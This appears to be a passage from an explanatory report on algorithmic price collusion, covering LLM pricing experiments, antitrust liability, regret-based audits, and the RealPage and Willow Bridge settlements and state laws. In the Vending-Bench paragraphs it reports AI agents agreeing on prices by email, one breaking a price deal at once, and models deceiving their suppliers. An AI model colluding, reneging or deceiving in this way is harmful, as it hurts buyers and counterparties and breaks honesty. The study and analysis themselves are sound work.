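Much of the objection about speed doesn't apply to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because they need no special training to set prices and can reason about competitors from the start. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices for both sellers in the market from the Bologna experiment. Each copy of the model received up to 100 periods of past prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for its next turn. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention collusion.

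Prices rose well above the competitive level within 300 periods, but how high they went depended on the wording of the instructions. When the instructions emphasized profit, the two sellers together earned close to what a monopolist would. When the instructions included a reminder that a lower price usually sells more, prices were lower but still above the competitive level.

The models often produced notes about wanting to avoid a price war. To test whether these notes affected their prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulation and replaced a model's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The model's next price rose by 0.039 on average. Sentences about undercutting the competitor lowered it by 0.038.

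A February 2026 repeat of the main experiment used GPT-5.2. The average price was 1.79. Average profit was 27.19, compared with 22.29 at the competitive level and 33.75 at the monopoly level, a profit gain of about 43 percent by the Bologna measure. GPT-5.2 was far more capable than GPT-4, but it still didn't compete prices down.

How a company sets up the model can matter as much as which model it uses. In the market with identical products, Bichler and colleagues found that language models kept prices high when they chose a new price every period from a full record that included the rival's prices. Models that worked from summaries of their own profits and revised their strategy only every 25 periods moved towards competitive prices. The two set-ups differed in several ways, so access to the rival's prices may not explain the result.

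Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested the role of data more directly, using a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Two sellers that could see each other's past prices charged 22 percent more than the competitive price. When one of them lost access to its rival's prices, the markup fell to 7 percent. The seller without the data couldn't tell whether its rival was cooperating, so it held its price steady, and the other seller undercut it.

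The paper presents this as support for the theory behind the government's case against RealPage, but the support is limited. The experiment took data away from only one seller, while a ban on pooling would apply to every landlord that uses the software. The data were also a single rival's posted prices, not confidential leases from hundreds of buildings. And with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, most of the price increase remained when one seller lost the data. Prices were 57 percent above the competitive level when both sellers had the data and 42 percent above it when only one did.

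The results on the number of sellers may matter more for apartments. With DeepSeek, prices were 36 percent above the competitive level with three sellers, 11 percent with four and 3 percent with five. A large city has far more than five landlords, so it would probably be hard for separate algorithms to keep rents high across the whole city, unless tenants choose among just a few nearby buildings. A common adviser with data from many landlords could do it more easily, which makes the hub-and-spoke account of RealPage more plausible than one based on independent learning.

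In all these experiments the models could communicate only through their prices. In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the AI testing company Andon Labs, models run competing vending machines and can also email one another. Andon Labs reported in February 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had proposed common prices to its rivals. The model later wrote that "my pricing coordination worked", according to *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026).

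Later models have varied in how much they collude. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, but less than its predecessors. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 was the only one of three models to start price collusion in the Arena. In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8.

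In a test reported that summer, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3 also coordinated prices by email, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). All three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14 (Reece, 2026). In September, however, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no collusion among three newer models, though all three deceived their suppliers. The finding is based on only four games, so it doesn't show that models have stopped colluding.

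The emails set these cases apart from tacit collusion. If human managers had written them, they would be direct evidence of price fixing, the kind of evidence the renters suing RealPage lacked. But Section 1 applies to agreements between people or companies, so a court would have to decide whether an owner who asked only for profit was a party to the deal its software made.

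## Who is liable for prices set by learning software, and what rules now limit it?

Companies that agree to fix prices are liable under US law whether or not they use software. Companies that knowingly feed confidential data into a shared pricing program may be liable too. But when each company runs its own program and the programs learn by themselves to keep prices high, there is usually no agreement for Section 1 of the Sherman Act to forbid. Most rules adopted since 2024 deal with shared programs.

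### What the people behind the software knew

Competitors who agree to fix prices are liable even if software carries out the agreement. In 2015, David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon, pleaded guilty to agreeing with other sellers to use algorithms that coordinated their prices, and accepted a $20,000 fine. When the Justice Department sued RealPage, Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco said that "training a machine to break the law is still breaking the law".

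A program that competitors share is harder to judge because each user may have a contract only with the vendor. Attorney General Merrick Garland argued that landlords can't escape the Sherman Act by using software to share their confidential data. Several courts have let claims about pooled data go forward, but none has yet found anyone liable after a trial.

In Europe, liability can depend on whether a company knew what a shared platform was doing. In *Eturas* (2016), the operator of a booking system shared by Lithuanian travel agencies messaged them about a 3 percent cap on online discounts, then imposed it. The EU's Court of Justice held that agencies that knew of the message could be presumed to have colluded unless they had, for example, publicly objected or told the authorities. It also held that sending the message did not by itself prove they knew of it. By that reasoning, a landlord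 that knew RealPage used its clients' data to price one another's apartments would have a weaker defence than one whose vendor pooled data without telling it.

If two landlords' separate programs learn not to undercut each other, the result is tacit collusion, which is lawful. Monaco's remark doesn't apply to these landlords, because a company that trains a program to maximise profit has not trained it to break the law.

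The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair methods of competition without proving an agreement, but courts have limited that power. In 1984 a federal appeals court overturned the agency's order against four makers of petrol additives that had used similar pricing practices. The court required evidence that the companies meant to harm competition or had no legitimate business reason for those practices. A landlord using profit-maximising software would probably have such a reason.

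Andon Labs' simulations, in which language models agreed on prices by email, raise a different problem because no person made the deal. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), a federal appeals court held that a company can be liable for an employee's antitrust violation even if it told the employee not to commit it. If courts treated software like an employee, its owner could be liable for a cartel it never asked for. Courts could instead decide that a conspiracy requires some human understanding. The first approach gives companies more reason to supervise their software, because under the second they could reduce their risk of liability by knowing less about what it does.

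### Two proposals for programs that learn alone

The economist Joseph Harrington proposed banning some pricing algorithms outright in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2018). Courts look for agreements partly because they can't see the strategy in a manager's head, but a regulator could inspect a program's strategy by reading its code, or by feeding it invented market data and watching how it responds. Under his proposal, a program that punished a rival's price cut in a forbidden way would be illegal even if its owner had never spoken to a competitor.

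Deciding what to forbid is difficult because competitive sellers also respond to price cuts. Harrington suggested running learning programs in simulated markets and looking for properties that appear when prices end up high but not when they end up competitive. Researchers would then rerun the simulations without the suspect strategies to see whether prices fell. But the experiments on learned collusion showed that results depend heavily on the algorithm and the market, so a list of suspect strategies drawn from one simulation might not suit another. A large language model's pricing strategy also isn't written down as a set of rules, so a regulator would learn little from reading the code and would have to test the model's responses.

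Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, proposed auditing a program's sales records instead. They measure calibrated regret, the profit a seller missed by not replacing each of its prices with a better one. An auditor groups the periods in which the program charged the same price, then checks whether another price would have earned more in those periods if competitors' prices had stayed the same. Grouping by price accounts for information the seller had at the time. For example, if a landlord charges more in weeks when a local employer is hiring, the audit doesn't compare those weeks with quiet ones.

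In the simulated market from the Bologna experiment, when both sellers charged 1.78, either could have raised its profit for that period from about 0.323 to 0.355 by charging 1.62. Each seller's regret is the difference, about 0.032 per period or 10 percent of its profit, and each would fail a strict audit. At the competitive price of 1.47, neither seller could have gained by changing its price alone, so regret is zero. The colluding sellers show regret because they pass up an immediate gain to avoid retaliation, and the audit does not account for retaliation.

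Auditors don't need to determine whether a program colluded or just learned badly, since either would show up as regret in the records. That makes the audit easier to apply than a ban on particular strategies, but it could also penalise a company for clumsy software. The proposal's answer is that a good algorithm can collect enough data to pass.

Collecting the data could be expensive, though. In the 2024 version, a program had to give every allowed price some chance of being used, so that the auditor could estimate what each would have earned. A landlord would occasionally have to quote rents it knew were foolish. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025), by Hartline, Wang and Zhang, drops this requirement. The auditor instead calculates the highest regret consistent with the available data, and the seller passes if that figure is low. Sellers can leave some prices untried,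 but the missing data can raise the figure and make the audit harder to pass.

The 2025 paper also describes a way to cheat the audit. Auditors may not know a seller's true costs, so a program can pass by pricing as if they were higher. In the Bologna market, each unit costs 1 to supply, but a price of 1.78 would be competitive if the cost were about 1.35. Two colluding sellers that behaved as if they had that higher cost would show no regret. Hartline and colleagues suggest that regulators limit the costs a seller may claim to a reasonable range for its industry. A typical apartment is also leased only about once a year, so a single building may produce too few leases for a reliable audit.

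Both proposals would make some pricing unlawful for software that remains lawful for people. No US law has adopted either one.

### The RealPage settlement as a rule for an AI system

The consent decree that a federal judge approved in May 2026 is more conventional. It restricts the data RealPage's software may use and some of what the software does with them, but it doesn't set a test for the resulting rents.

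At runtime, RealPage may no longer use nonpublic data from competing landlords' properties to recommend a rent, with limited exceptions. For a building with less than two years of its own records, RealPage may use another owner's data if the building's owner has no comparable building. That data must come from a different metropolitan area, and RealPage can't use the same data for competing owners in one area. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, this lets smaller and newer landlords use the software without giving neighbouring buildings a common source of data. RealPage may also make limited use of market surveys from before the end of September 2024, but may not conduct new ones for its pricing software.

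The rules for model training are looser. RealPage may train its models on competitors' nonpublic data if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases. A two-year lease signed 13 months ago is normally off limits because it is still running. But leases in a database copy at least 16 months old don't count as active, even if a few haven't ended. The Department considered this safe because only about 7 percent of US leases last longer than a year.

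The rules place extra limits on the use of competitors' rents. RealPage may use them to train only one model, AI Supply II, which predicts whether a tenant will accept a renewal offer and so needs the offer as an input. RealPage can't use them to calculate a market rent or to rank a building against its competitors.

The decree also limits how local the models can be. Future models trained on competitors' nonpublic data are barred from capturing geographic differences within the country, while the three existing AIRM models may distinguish between states but nothing smaller. The Department reasoned that states tend to be larger than local rental markets, but the decree's definition of "States" includes the District of Columbia, which is only part of a metropolitan area. A model that distinguished the District from its neighbours could therefore capture differences within a single local market.

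Other terms change features that allegedly made rents slow to fall. According to the government's complaint, the software would not recommend a rent below a floor based on competitors' data, but could recommend one above the matching ceiling. RealPage must now let landlords go as far below the floor as above the ceiling. Landlords must choose the limits on daily changes, which must be the same for increases and decreases. The software may not lower a building's target number of leases, a change that would raise the recommended rent. Landlords must also set their own limits for auto-accept, and RealPage may not reward them for accepting recommendations or make recommendations harder to reject.

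A monitor, chosen by the Department and paid by RealPage, can inspect the software's code, its training records and how it calculates rents. The monitor serves for three years, and the Department can extend the term by up to 18 months. The monitor's annual reports go to the government and are generally confidential, so tenants may never learn what the monitor finds. The decree lasts seven years, though the Department can end it after four. It includes no fine and no admission of wrongdoing. RealPage said the terms "bless the legality" of changes it had already made or planned, according to Common Dreams.

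### Did the settlement leave too much in place?

The American Antitrust Institute (2026), a nonprofit that favours strong antitrust enforcement, argued that RealPage could still coordinate rents by giving competing landlords the same pricing rules. Suppose RealPage recommended an arbitrary 20 percent increase to every client in a city. Each landlord might feel safe raising rents by 10 percent, knowing that its competitors had probably received similar advice. Rents could then rise together without the use of confidential data, even though almost none of the landlords had accepted the full 20 percent increase.

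The example is extreme, since RealPage would find it hard to explain such advice to a monitor, but it shows a gap in the decree. The decree makes it easier for landlords to refuse recommendations, yet a common recommendation can affect rents even when landlords depart from it. In the experiment by Rebholz and colleagues, players were free to ignore biased advice and still kept production low, which gives some support to this concern.

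The institute also objected to an exception for owner-inputted data, the figures about competing properties that a landlord enters into the software. A landlord could collect its rivals' lease projections and have RealPage use them in that landlord's recommendations. The institute is right that the runtime ban doesn't cover such data, which matters most for LRO because it works with figures that landlords enter. But the institute's claim that RealPage may also train models on this data is wrong. The decree text published by the U.S. Department of Justice forbids that, and it also bars RealPage from passing one landlord's entries to another in any form.

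A third objection, from the institute, was that RealPage might read the ban on competitors' data as covering only data from landlords that don't use its pricing software, which would let it keep pooling its clients' data. The institute considered this the less natural reading. The decree also tells courts to interpret its terms in light of their purpose of restoring competition, and lets them punish violations even where a term's wording is unclear, so RealPage would be taking a considerable risk by relying on the loophole.

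In its *Response to Public Comments* (2026), the Justice Department wrote that it had carefully considered eight comments and still supported the settlement. Perlman's *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns* (2026) reported that the government told the court the deal fully resolved the issues with landlords' use of the software. The Department had earlier explained that settling avoided the time, expense and uncertainty of a trial. It can ask the court for further remedies within five years if the decree fails to repair the harm.

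That power is valuable only if someone checks what happens to rents. The monitor checks whether RealPage follows the decree, but rents could stay above the competitive level even with full compliance. The institute's most useful suggestion was therefore that the Department track rents in the affected cities.

### A stricter rule for Willow Bridge

The Department's proposed settlement with Willow Bridge, filed in July 2026, is stricter about training. Willow Bridge manages more than 240,000 apartments and has its own pricing software, RaMI. The settlement would bar RaMI from using other companies' nonpublic data, however old, in training or at runtime. Willow Bridge manages buildings for different owners, and it could not pool those owners' rents, discounts or occupancy rates to train the software. It also could not agree with a competing manager, even tacitly, to use a particular pricing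 product, the kind of agreement between competitors that forms the rim of a hub-and-spoke conspiracy.

The U.S. Department of Justice's proposed judgment also lets Willow Bridge replace RaMI with any product that complies with the RealPage decree, including RealPage's own. Willow Bridge could therefore give up software trained without competitors' data and rent software trained on their year-old leases. The strict rule for RaMI seems unnecessary if old data are harmless, and the exception undermines it if they aren't. The Department may not have wanted to ban a customer from buying a product it had just approved, but the result favours RealPage over a landlord that builds its own software.

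### State and city laws

A consent decree binds only the parties to it, so legislators have written rules that apply more broadly. San Francisco's 2024 ordinance forbids selling or using software that analyzes competitors' nonpublic data to recommend rents or occupancy levels for apartments in the city. Liability does not require proof of an agreement among landlords, and each violation can cost up to $1,000. The ordinance does not cover software that relies only on public data.

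California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, applies to every industry. It covers any pricing method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data, with no exception for public data. A company that uses or distributes such a method is liable under the law only if it does so as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or if it coerces someone into adopting the recommended price. RealPage's alleged pressure on landlords would test how much persuasion amounts to coercion. The law also makes it easier to start a lawsuit under California's antitrust statute, because plaintiffs don't have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action.

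New York's law, signed in October 2025, goes furthest for housing. It applies to software that collects rents, supply levels or lease dates from two or more landlords, analyzes them and recommends rents or other lease terms. A landlord that follows such recommendations is liable if it acts knowingly or recklessly, and so is a company that supplies the software to help landlords avoid competing. Prosecutors don't need to prove a separate agreement among the landlords, and the law covers public data. It could also be read to cover a landlord whose own program collects rents from competitors' websites.

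RealPage has challenged this kind of law as a violation of free speech. In April 2025 it sued Berkeley, California, over the city's ban, and the city postponed the ban. In November 2025 it sued New York's attorney general over the state's law, arguing that its recommendations are lawful advice and that the state can't forbid advice based on public information. By the end of 2025, no court had decided whether either law was constitutional.

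The First Amendment has never protected price fixing merely because people do it with words, so a ban on helping landlords carry out an agreement should survive. RealPage has a better argument against the part of New York's law that forbids advice drawn from published rents even without proof of an agreement. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale and use of data on doctors' prescriptions, and treated creating and sharing information as speech. New York can answer that it regulates how landlords set rents, and that the advice matters only because they act on it. San Francisco's narrower ordinance would be easier to defend.

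Broad bans may also cost tenants money. Calder-Wang and Kim found that buildings with pricing software cut rents more than others during downturns, so tenants could lose some of those cuts if landlords had to return to slower methods. The American Antitrust Institute cited the same research when it asked why RealPage would accept training limits that should make its software worse at predicting local demand. It suspected that RealPage could make up for the limits with detailed public data, such as Zillow's monthly figures on local rents. If so, much of the efficiency, and perhaps much of the coordination, would survive a ban on nonpublic data.

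Lee Hepner of the American Economic Liberties Project, an anti-monopoly group, said in response to the RealPage settlement that "fixing prices based on public data sets is still price fixing", as Common Dreams reported. That is correct if the landlords have agreed to do it, but competition also requires landlords to check their competitors' advertised rents. A complete exemption for public data still looks risky, because German petrol stations must report their prices to a public database, and margins rose after neighbouring stations adopted pricing software. California's approach fits this evidence better than a ban on public data, because it lets companies use competitors' published prices unless they conspire or coerce. But it would not stop two separate programs from learning to keep prices high.
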